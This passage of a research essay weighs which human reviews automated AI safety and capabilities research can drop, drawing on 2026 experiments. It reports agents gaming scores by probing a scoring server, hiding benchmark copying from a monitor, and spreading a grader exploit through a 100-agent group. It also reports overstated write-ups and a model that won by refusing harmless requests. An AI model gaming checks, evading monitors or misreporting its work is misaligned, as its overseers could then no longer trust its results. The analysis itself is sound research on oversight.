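| Ten papers, treated as independent (q = 0) | 0.0004%, or about 1 in 236,000 |
| Three papers that share an assumption (q = 10%) | 3.2% |
| Ten papers that share it | 2.4% |
| A hundred papers that share it | 2.4% |
| Ten papers, after a check that lowers q to 1% | 0.25% |

The term in brackets never falls below q, so after the first few papers more research of the same kind barely helps. A sceptical reader who treated the papers as independent but halved the weight of each, counting each result as only 1.5 times as likely, would get 0.4%, which is also too low. Checking the assumption helps far more than adding papers. Someone who asks what the ten papers have in common might find a problem that a person reviewing them one at a time could miss.

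Investors made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they used data from years of rising house prices to estimate how strongly mortgage defaults were correlated. The overlap between alignment papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that ruled this out fail together. A company could keep the overlaps simple by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent picks them, the company has to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

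### A checkpoint can be necessary and still fail

A company cannot use safety results to decide whether to release a model without judging what the proxies show. That judgement is therefore necessary, but the argument does not require a human to make it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do these tasks reliably, because human approval does not indicate that the work is correct. The human checkpoint is necessary only until someone shows that an AI judges at least as well as a human.

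The people at that checkpoint may also approve the wrong model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research "could survive extensive human checks" and still be catastrophically wrong. In the cost model, the safety team's one-hour review would no longer be worth doing below a detection rate of about 2.5%, although the errors would be as harmful as before. The company would then gain little from either keeping or dropping the review, because it catches few errors and takes only an hour. The company could also refuse to rely on the finding and hold the model back.

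Two lines of research might produce a better judge, but each has an unsolved problem. In the first, developers train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people cannot. To confirm that it does, they need either a way to check the harder tasks or a theory good enough to predict the result. The second is scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided. In a debate, for instance, two agents argue and a person rules on the decisive point. Such methods break a hard question into smaller ones, but some of these will still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately faulty model reveals about the next agent. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine answers whose uncertainties overlap.

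Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these methods on problems that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, or on finished research that the agents have not seen. But *Automation collapse*, an earlier note on automated safety work, argues that if people validate automated alignment research through experiments, humans will still have to do the safety assurance, much as they would for methods that humans wrote. Engineers can turn part of that assurance into measurement by listing the situations that matter and recording which ones their tests have covered. This shows how thorough the tests are, but somebody still has to judge whether they test the right thing.

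### Research that experiments can check

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in a 2025 essay, where he expects people to judge much of alignment research quite well. He sorts research into three kinds (improving a metric, ordinary empirical science and conceptual work) by how people can check it, not by how much thought it takes. No single metric can answer some questions in empirical research, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but researchers can test rival answers with more experiments. Experiments and formal proofs don't help much in conceptual research.

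Conceptual research in this sense includes philosophy, theories of how an AI might become dangerous, and safety strategies that nobody can test yet. It excludes relativity, because physicists could check its predictions. Carlsmith thinks humans have a strong record in the empirical sciences, where experts have often reached agreement, but a fairly weak one in conceptual fields, where disagreements persist.

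Capabilities researchers also do ordinary empirical science. They interpret data and choose between experiments, and agents that cheat on coding tasks or flatter a manager's bad plan slow their work too. Two participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that telling good ideas from bad ones would be a bigger obstacle to automation than producing ideas. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems, and Carlsmith expects the solutions to help with empirical alignment research. But he also cautions that mistakes may do less harm in other fields than in alignment, and that the solutions may arrive only after AI progress has become too fast to leave time for safety work.

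Much therefore depends on how much conceptual research a company needs. Carlsmith assumes that building superintelligence safely will take a lot of it, but is cautiously optimistic that mostly empirical work would be enough to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. A company could then use automated empirical research to find out how to supervise conceptual research. Even so, Carlsmith regards the safety case for such an AI as partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, the same task that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

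If Carlsmith is right, most human review of empirical safety work is a choice, and a team should keep it where it is worthwhile. Human judgement is necessary on questions that no experiment can settle, until people know how to supervise an AI that answers them. In the meantime, Carlsmith would let automated work continue while people review it, and have them step in only when they find a problem.

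One reader objected in a comment on the essay that ordinary science depends more on conceptual insight than this division suggests. The reader had found two conflicting figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after release. Repeating both measurements would only confirm both numbers. Resolving the conflict requires realising that one method measures something else, probably how quickly the neurotransmitter leaves the gap between two nerve cells. The commenter suspected that some alignment experiments also fail to measure what the researchers think they measure.

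Carlsmith replied that once an AI proposes an explanation like this, people can probably test it. The commenter answered with a harder case, in which an AI claims that a paper has overlooked nothing. A reviewer can usually check a claim that something is missing, but not a claim that nothing is. An omission can therefore easily become a silent failure, and an AI reviewer that is good at finding faults in what a paper contains may not help catch it.

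### An outer test for capabilities

Another commenter argued that capabilities research has an advantage that may be impossible to remove. People can ultimately judge it by objective measures such as revenue from AI or, later, the world's output of chips and electricity, but they can judge alignment only by opinion, which may be wrong. A capabilities team can also try again after a failure, while a failure of alignment may be permanent. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate however hard people work on automating alignment, and that society would have to slow capabilities research through laws or norms. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

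A further comment describes such a test that requires little expertise. An owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner withdraws the billion, waits a year, and grants the reward only if no lawbreaking or scandal has come to light. The owner needs competent lawyers and accountants but does not need to understand the business plan. This arrangement does not work for alignment, because nobody could withhold the reward after an AI takeover, the failure that matters most.

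Revenue is a slow and imprecise check, though. A company may learn from poor sales that its new model is a disappointment, but not which of several hundred training changes caused the problem. Sales also cannot show that the team discarded a good idea because of a faulty experiment. And a change can raise revenue while making the model less safe, for instance by making it flatter its users.

The outer-test argument supports treating most human review in capabilities research as chosen rather than necessary. A company that drops this review still gets usable models, and will probably find out eventually if they are bad. In safety research, the argument most strongly supports human judgement in the decision to release a powerful model, because no later test can replace a judgement made beforehand. It does not show that a person must read every experiment leading up to that decision.

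The strength of this contrast also changes over time. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can reliably test alignment methods on models weaker than humans. The risk is low with such models, and they often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning. Safety teams therefore have useful filters now, but it is unclear how long these will remain useful.

### Leike's case for automating alignment research

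Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, relies on those filters in the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. The main one is automated auditing. An AI auditor puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI then judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. Targeted training nearly eliminated one group of failures, known as agentic misalignment. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

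According to Leike, people need an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to do it well; they do not need to align a superintelligence themselves. They could read and understand this AI's work because alignment research is their own field. Several parts of alignment research already have a metric, such as performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between a weak teacher and a fully trained strong model that a training method closes.

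Fuzzy tasks are the weak point, as Leike admits. Anthropic worked on them for much of 2025 and made little progress. In April 2026, Leike wrote on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. The January essay proposes some substitutes for taste. Agents could try many ideas, including some that a person with good taste would rule out, then filter the findings and replicate the interesting ones many times. Replication exposes chance results but not biases that the agents share.

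Leike adds that decisions about taste take up very little of researchers' time. By Amdahl's law, however, if even 5% of the original work stayed at human speed, the overall speed-up would be limited to a factor of 20.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, replied to the essay and later repeated the reply in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. He argues that people can trust human science because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, rather than because individual scientists have excellent judgement. That protection disappears if one model or a few closely related models do all the research. A team also can't just hand the fuzzy decisions to people, because an agent makes dozens of them in any large task, from what to plot to which patterns to mention. Pfau also expects these decisions to get worse as models move beyond the range where human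 examples can guide them.

Leike answered that people would go on evaluating the important results for some time and could correct shared errors when they found them. Leike thought that most of the small decisions do not matter much, and that a human-level AI would not have to go far beyond human examples, since a company could collect data from its own alignment researchers. Pfau was not satisfied, arguing that an agent that reads and writes far more research than any person may develop good instincts that it cannot explain. People would then have to let it make research decisions for reasons they don't understand or give up much of its productivity.

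Neither of them measured how much the small decisions matter. If most are harmless and independent, reviewing the important results is enough. But if hundreds of harmless-looking choices all favor the same result, they could add up to a biased conclusion, as with the ten papers, and a person who reads only the conclusion would probably miss the bias. Pfau's argument gives companies a reason to have different models, or people working separately, repeat the most important studies, though it doesn't make reviewing every choice any more feasible.

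Leike treats checkpoints within a project as chosen, but keeps people at the point where somebody relies on an important result. This position is easiest to defend where a metric exists. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the technical paper on the deception project, cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research. But before the final hand-over to an AI researcher, people would need grounds for trusting it with work that they could no longer follow. Some alignment researchers expect to depend on such work. Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the solution, but somebody would still have to judge whether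 it was right.

### Code that nobody has read

The contrast between the two fields also assumes that errors in capabilities research come to light without much reading, which is doubtful if AI-written code is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues count writing the code for an experiment as a crisp task. Writing code for a programming contest is crisp, because a program checks every entry. But an experiment usually has only a written specification, which rarely covers every detail, such as how to handle unbalanced data or which anomalies to report. Checking whether the code does what the researcher meant therefore takes some judgement. Bowkis and colleagues themselves note that tasks which look crisp contain many judgement calls.

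If a team skips reading the code and fixes faults when they show up in the results, as some developers say it can, it will find only the faults that affect something it looks at. Suppose a bug in a scoring script favours some training methods over others. The automatic tests pass because they check only that the data flow through correctly. The team adopts a poor method, drops a better one, and repeats the mistake in each further round that uses the script. Researchers also tend to investigate disappointing results and accept welcome ones, so errors that make a method look better than it is last longest.

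Capabilities teams can collect silent failures in this way too. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a flaw in a trained model may be impossible to detect and is expensive to fix, since the company has to retrain the model. In the cost model, the capabilities team should start reviewing when an error would lose it 629 hours, and retraining a large model could easily exceed that. For an ordinary 50-hour loss, review would be worthwhile only if the filter caught fewer than about 35% of errors. So the argument justifies reading the code behind expensive training runs and shared benchmarks, but it is much weaker for small experiments that the team will soon replace.

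Bodkin and colleagues propose spot checks instead of human review of every change. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. The session is like an oral exam and might last 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. They must explain the design, code and process in depth, and show that they took proper care with the findings. They don't have to explain the neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already understands.

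At least one person has to understand each important aspect of the work. If nobody does, the company must pause releases that depend on that aspect until the team has fixed this. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The auditors can work from a sample because they are looking for a general loss of understanding, not individual bugs. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

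Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to find out whether reviewers are paying less attention. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. But the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines fell to 46% of its 2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with it.

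Fewer comments per line may mean that reviewers paid less attention, or just that the code was longer and more routine. Comments per line also fell in changes without detected AI use, which suggests that AI authorship is not the only cause, unless much AI use went undetected. Open-source projects may also differ from the internal work of AI companies.

Companies have not yet tried these audits. Staff might cram for them, and auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to fail its teams, though Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice and outside supervision of the auditors as remedies. Even a well-run audit would have a limit, because a team can understand its work without finding the errors in it. The team could explain every line of ten experiments and still not notice an assumption that all ten share.

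Bodkin and colleagues insist on human understanding until a strong safety case supports doing without it. They cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is partly a demand for human authority, which more accurate AI reviewers would not satisfy. Since a company can train useful models with code that nobody has read, the checkpoint is chosen, though it may well be worthwhile. The case for requiring human understanding is stronger for code that produces evidence for an overall safety assessment. A script's score is no basis for releasing a model unless a person or a reliable automated check has established what the script measures.

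### Institutions as the bottleneck

A safety team could settle all these questions about judgement and still be slow. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, criticises the belief that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities. Some forecasters infer from that belief that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main limit is structural barriers rather than a lack of intelligence, and that useful automation depends on building institutional capacity. If a company needs nine months to hire reviewers and agree on who may stop a release, it has three months of a 12-month period left to use those reviewers, however capable its agents are.

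Such delays are not inherent, because an organisation could remove them without making its research useless. But it may never have decided that they were worth having. A committee that meets once a month may do so out of habit, and a safety team may lack access to a model because nobody has arranged it. Removing these delays need not raise the error rate, so a company can do that before it considers dropping any reviews. The changes may be slow, however, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that institutions change over years while models improve over months.

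Capabilities teams face institutional limits too. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that any laboratory could run agents for millions of hours and make little progress if its experiments, review or authority cannot keep up with the output. These limits hold back safety research more than capabilities research only if safety results need more decisions before anyone can use them. That is plausible where a capabilities team can adopt a change based on a benchmark score, while a safety team has to persuade managers to delay a product. Such a safety team would gain little from dropping its own reviews, since its finished work would still have to wait for the managers.

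## Experiments in which a benchmark replaced human review

In several experiments from 2026, agents worked for days while nobody read their ideas, code or results, and a score determined what they kept. These experiments come closest to directly testing which human checkpoints research can do without. But people still chose the tasks, and mostly chose ones whose results could be scored.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

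Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small teacher model labels examples, often wrongly, and a student model about eight times its size learns from those labels. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents looked for training methods that would raise the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with the correct labels.

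Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because two people working eight-hour days would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and the researchers weren't looking for new methods.

During the run, nobody approved ideas, reviewed code or decided which results to build on. In trial runs, a fixed workflow had made the agents do worse because it pushed them into full experiments before they had tried an idea on a small scale. People had chosen the problem, the models, the data and the scoring rule, and had given each agent a vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. The directions helped, since agents without them soon settled on similar ideas. But according to *Automated Alignment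 Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own project, the undirected agents still scored almost three times as high as the two human researchers. Setting a direction was therefore a chosen checkpoint here, while setting the scoring rule was a necessary one, because without it the agents would have had nothing to pursue. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

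The agents also gamed the score. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, where the models had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs against tests and used the results as their answers. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models were usually right. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.

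The most direct attack was on the scoring server, which accepted unlimited submissions. An agent would change its answer to one yes-or-no test question, resubmit, and see from the change in score which answer was right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any looser limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

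The score was good at filtering out ideas that didn't work, but it rose for a leaked label as well as for a better method. Testing on unfamiliar data did not reliably separate the two. On maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions from other sources, presumably because those questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to game. They also detected the hacks and disqualified those entries, so people still inspected the methods after the run. This took fairly little time, because understanding a method was much faster than inventing one would have been.

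Wen and colleagues then tried the agents' two leading methods on new tasks. The better one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. They also ran one leading method in Anthropic's production training system on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, where it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, since they tried only one crude way of eliciting the larger model's judgments. A single attempt is weak evidence about whether such methods can work at that scale, but without these tests a team would have had only the earlier score of 0.97 to judge the methods by.

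### Ten safety problems that already had benchmarks

Chen and colleagues ran ten projects, each on a different alignment failure. The design of the deception project closed several of these loopholes. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers and never saw the test questions, so they could not use the trick of flipping one answer at a time. An AI monitor inspected the code, a job people had done for the earlier project.

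For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and a leading method also worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Automated audits showed an improvement for almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. Every researcher had at least a year of experience and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair. The researchers could not improve their proposals because they never saw results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

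In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving a team of five agents five different human ideas did not help either, because the agents soon converged on one family of methods. For problems like these, a human choice of research direction seems to be a checkpoint that teams can drop with almost no loss in performance.

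The choice of benchmarks mattered far more. In one experiment, agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its input. With only one benchmark to improve, they closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. When the same method was tested on two related benchmarks the agents had not seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but almost none of the gain carried over to the others.

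The methods did generalise with three to five benchmarks, so the human work at the start made the later automation possible. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand. If each of the ten failures needed five benchmarks, they would have to read 2,500 items. At a minute each, that would take about a week of human work, which faster agents would not shorten.

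Even so, the scoring missed some damage. A method failed the check on general abilities only if its score dropped by too much to be chance, and with 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could have been chance. But if the methods did no harm and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The check was applied to each method separately, so it could not detect this pattern. A person comparing the ten results would probably have noticed it.

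Above the middle of the ranking, higher scores also apparently brought little or no improvement in safety. For deception, the auditor rated the untrained model 7.5 on a scale where lower is safer, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the winner did only slightly better than the middle method (2.1 against 2.5). Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of these two failures, so their results don't settle whether the gains really flatten out.

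Other checks worked because somebody had foreseen the problem. In a week-long run that tackled ten failures at once in a larger model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 but was rejected, and the best one that passed every check scored 21.6. The rejected model looked safer largely because it refused more harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 failed the one on refusing harmless requests. Without that check, the agents would have delivered an unhelpful model that scored well on safety.

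Cheating was rarer than in the earlier project. The monitors confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. Most of the 39 were attempts to get a better score by running the same model again. In ten cases, an agent copied a benchmark's format into its training data while trying to avoid the monitor's notice. The monitor that confirmed the cases was the same model as the agents, so it may miss the same things they do. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

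Another experiment tested whether an existing model could help align a stronger successor, as a company would need in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for that kind of audit, so the score is not an independent test, unlike the hidden benchmarks in the main study.

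For safety problems that several good benchmarks already cover, these results support dropping most human checkpoints between the choice of benchmarks and the final judgement. Such problems make up more of safety research than the theoretical arguments alone might suggest. But an agent has no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and testing a fix for those takes many long runs. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities in such cases, because feedback on alignment is harder to obtain. They also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a model might behave well only when it recognises a test, and such a model would also have scored well in these experiments.

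### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Capabilities research has an even simpler version of this arrangement. In autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits one file of training code for a small language model and trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen, and otherwise discards it. People choose the starting code and the measure, but don't have to approve anything after that. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects of this type. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, has coding agents rewrite their own code and uses benchmark scores to decide which new versions to keep.

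Luck alone can make such a loop appear to progress. Suppose an agent tries 150 changes that have no effect, and scores vary randomly around the same value. A loop that keeps any change that beats the best score so far would keep between four and five of them on average, and its recorded best would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Rerunning the selected version many times corrects this, since the average of 200 runs has about a fourteenth of the random error of one run.

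*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which a benchmark replaced human review. The task was to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, and the testers ran every solution 200 times. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made real but shallow gains. The starting code made 10.5 passes through the training data, which was more than it needed, and every run of both models cut this to between 9 and 9.75. Anthropic's Claude Fable found bigger improvements, but it also did the most specification gaming, which means raising a score in ways the task's designer did not intend. Rerunning a solution does not expose gaming, because a trick that works once usually works 200 times. People had to do a good deal of regrading to separate the gaming from the genuine speed-up.

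If these loops were as productive as their scores suggest, algorithms in general should be improving faster. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation. It calls this a puzzle because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, with a simple model and little computing. Some progress may be missing from the public record because AI companies, which have announced efficiency gains from their own tools, may not publish the details. It is also possible that some of the gains measured on benchmarks don't carry over to other problems.

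Outsiders often can't tell which human checkpoints are necessary and which are chosen. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or the records of agents' actions needed to reproduce a run. Nine of the systems fed their own results back into the next round of work. Only one of those nine had an externally validated check inside that loop, and it predates language-model agents.

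### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Improving existing code is easier than inventing a new technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI that still judged results by a score but required agents to invent a training method. The method had to be as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the method. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

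The agents overstated these results in their write-ups, as the score showed, and a manager who had read only the write-ups would have overrated the work. For a capabilities team, then, measuring agents' results instead of reading their reports can be more reliable as well as faster. However, the test covers only one human invention, and people had already identified a problem on which a large improvement was possible.

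Kirgis and colleagues also removed the score. They obtained the research questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data fed to a model for tables. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing to write a publishable paper on each question. The original authors then graded the results.

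People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the agents' software, to extend the deadline by 24 hours and to ask for clearer writing. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Both papers still failed, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' hypotheses, but dropped the ambitious ones after weak tests on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A rule required 48 hours of exploration before any writing, but another AI agent could waive it by rating the exploration as sufficient.

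The agents had AI reviewers instead of a score. An agent that could see only the finished paper reviewed the drafts over about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and if anything, the agents were quick to give up their more impressive claims.

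In a loop like autoresearch, the program automatically discards a change that scores low. After a bad review, the agent has to decide whether to repair the paper or start again, and these agents decided badly. At least for papers of this standard, somebody with better judgement still had to decide, so the human checkpoint was necessary in mid-2026. The evidence comes from two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred approach to each question. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models.

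AI reviewers could not have replaced the graders with confidence either, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them. Other AI reviewers accept too many papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer, built for the AI Scientist system, that agreed with conference decisions about as often as human reviewers agree with each other. It did so by accepting far more papers, including about half of the recent ones that the conference had rejected. The team also submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop, after people had picked the most promising outputs at every stage, and one was good enough for acceptance.

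### A score for speed and a proof for correctness

In computer systems research, a score can measure one important property and leave out another. A consensus protocol lets several computers with copies of the same data agree on the order of commands, even when some machines or connections fail. Researchers want these protocols to be fast, which is easy to measure, and correct in every possible sequence of failures, which no finite set of tests can establish.

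In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) first gave an ordinary coding agent an existing protocol's code and 20 attempts to reduce its delay. The agent's best version averaged 180 milliseconds, against 196 for SwiftPaxos, the existing protocol it was trying to beat. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds and from well-known techniques. The versions from rounds 3 to 14 had defects that could make the service unavailable while a majority of the machines were still working, which a consensus protocol is largely meant to prevent. A search that selected only for low delay could have kept any of these versions.

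Burgelin and colleagues then built a more specialised system for the agent, with an organised library of published protocols, reusable code, tests that deliberately cause failures, and tools for writing proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify. In about 24 hours, at a cost of $199, the agent designed a new protocol and proved that the design was safe. When half of all commands changed the data, the protocol's average delay was 12.2% lower than that of the fastest alternative, but its 99th-percentile delay was 13.8% higher. When only 5% of commands changed the data, its average delay was 33.3% lower.

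A proof checks this kind of correctness better than a human reader does. Using the same tools, the agent also found four previously unreported safety flaws in existing protocols. Safety here means that the machines never give inconsistent results. But the proof covers a model of the protocol, and the running program could differ from that model. The proofs also do not yet cover liveness, the separate property that requests eventually get an answer. The unavailable services in the first experiment were liveness failures, so a safety proof would not have ruled them out.

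People decided what to prove, just as they had chosen the benchmarks in the alignment projects. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that research of this type still needs human experts to build a suitable system for the agent, steer it during the search and certify what it produces. This is a judgement about their own project, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much worse a non-expert would have done. The case for having experts build the system and certify the results is strong, because someone must know that a protocol needs both properties to notice that a proof covers only one. Expert steering may be easier to give up, since it mainly makes the search more productive.

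### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these projects used one agent, a few agents or a small team. A flaw in the score can do much more damage in a larger group. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a Google DeepMind paper about 100 agents that shared 71 open mathematical problems. In the first 57 minutes, they correctly solved 37. Then one agent discovered how to fool the automatic grader, and the trick spread through the group's shared library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the other 34. Judged by the score alone, the group would have seemed to be working almost twice as fast as before. About 24% of the agents objected, according to tbreak, a technology site, and some of them checked the fake proofs or warned others, but they had no way to stop it.

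*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece labeled as accepted or rejected.

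These results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row was excellent by the usual standard, since it approved only one of 172 cheats, a detection rate of over 99%. Yet about a third of the agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat themselves, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". The cost model assumes that an error does no further harm once a reviewer has found it, and that assumption fails here. The reviewer would stop nearly all the new cheats too, so the immediate loss is wasted work. But each attempt is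 another chance for a cheat to be approved, and a single approved cheat can change how most of the team behaves.

One cause of the cheating is that agents take acceptance as permission, which some cited in their written reasoning. With nothing in the record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a single sentence in their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. This result is a concern for all the designs above, because a team that replaces human review with a score has to explain the scoring rule to its agents. The other cause is that the record showed agents a cheat that passed the faulty test, which honest code always failed.

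Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes (39% against 32%). Chen and colleagues' agents began a fresh session for every new method, which may have limited carry-over, but they also shared a forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one run, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. This is weak evidence because results vary a lot between runs, but it suggests that the sharing that spreads cheating also makes the agents more productive.

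In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, and each of the others could see the code of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if it was already recorded as accepted. A human who reviews a sample of the work at the end of the week may therefore find the cheat too late to prevent most of the damage.

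Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. In another study, a Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models are more likely to cheat may depend on the setting. Vaid's tasks were also unusual because honest work could never pass and, in most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents have less reason to cheat when honest work can pass, so much of the responsibility for preventing cheating falls on whoever checks the tests before the agents start.

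## Experiments comparing human and AI judgement at the checkpoint

How much a team loses by dropping a human review depends on how many errors the reviewer would have found. Medical journals began measuring this long before AI agents wrote papers. They plant errors in a manuscript, send it to reviewers, and count how many the reviewers report.

### How many planted errors people find

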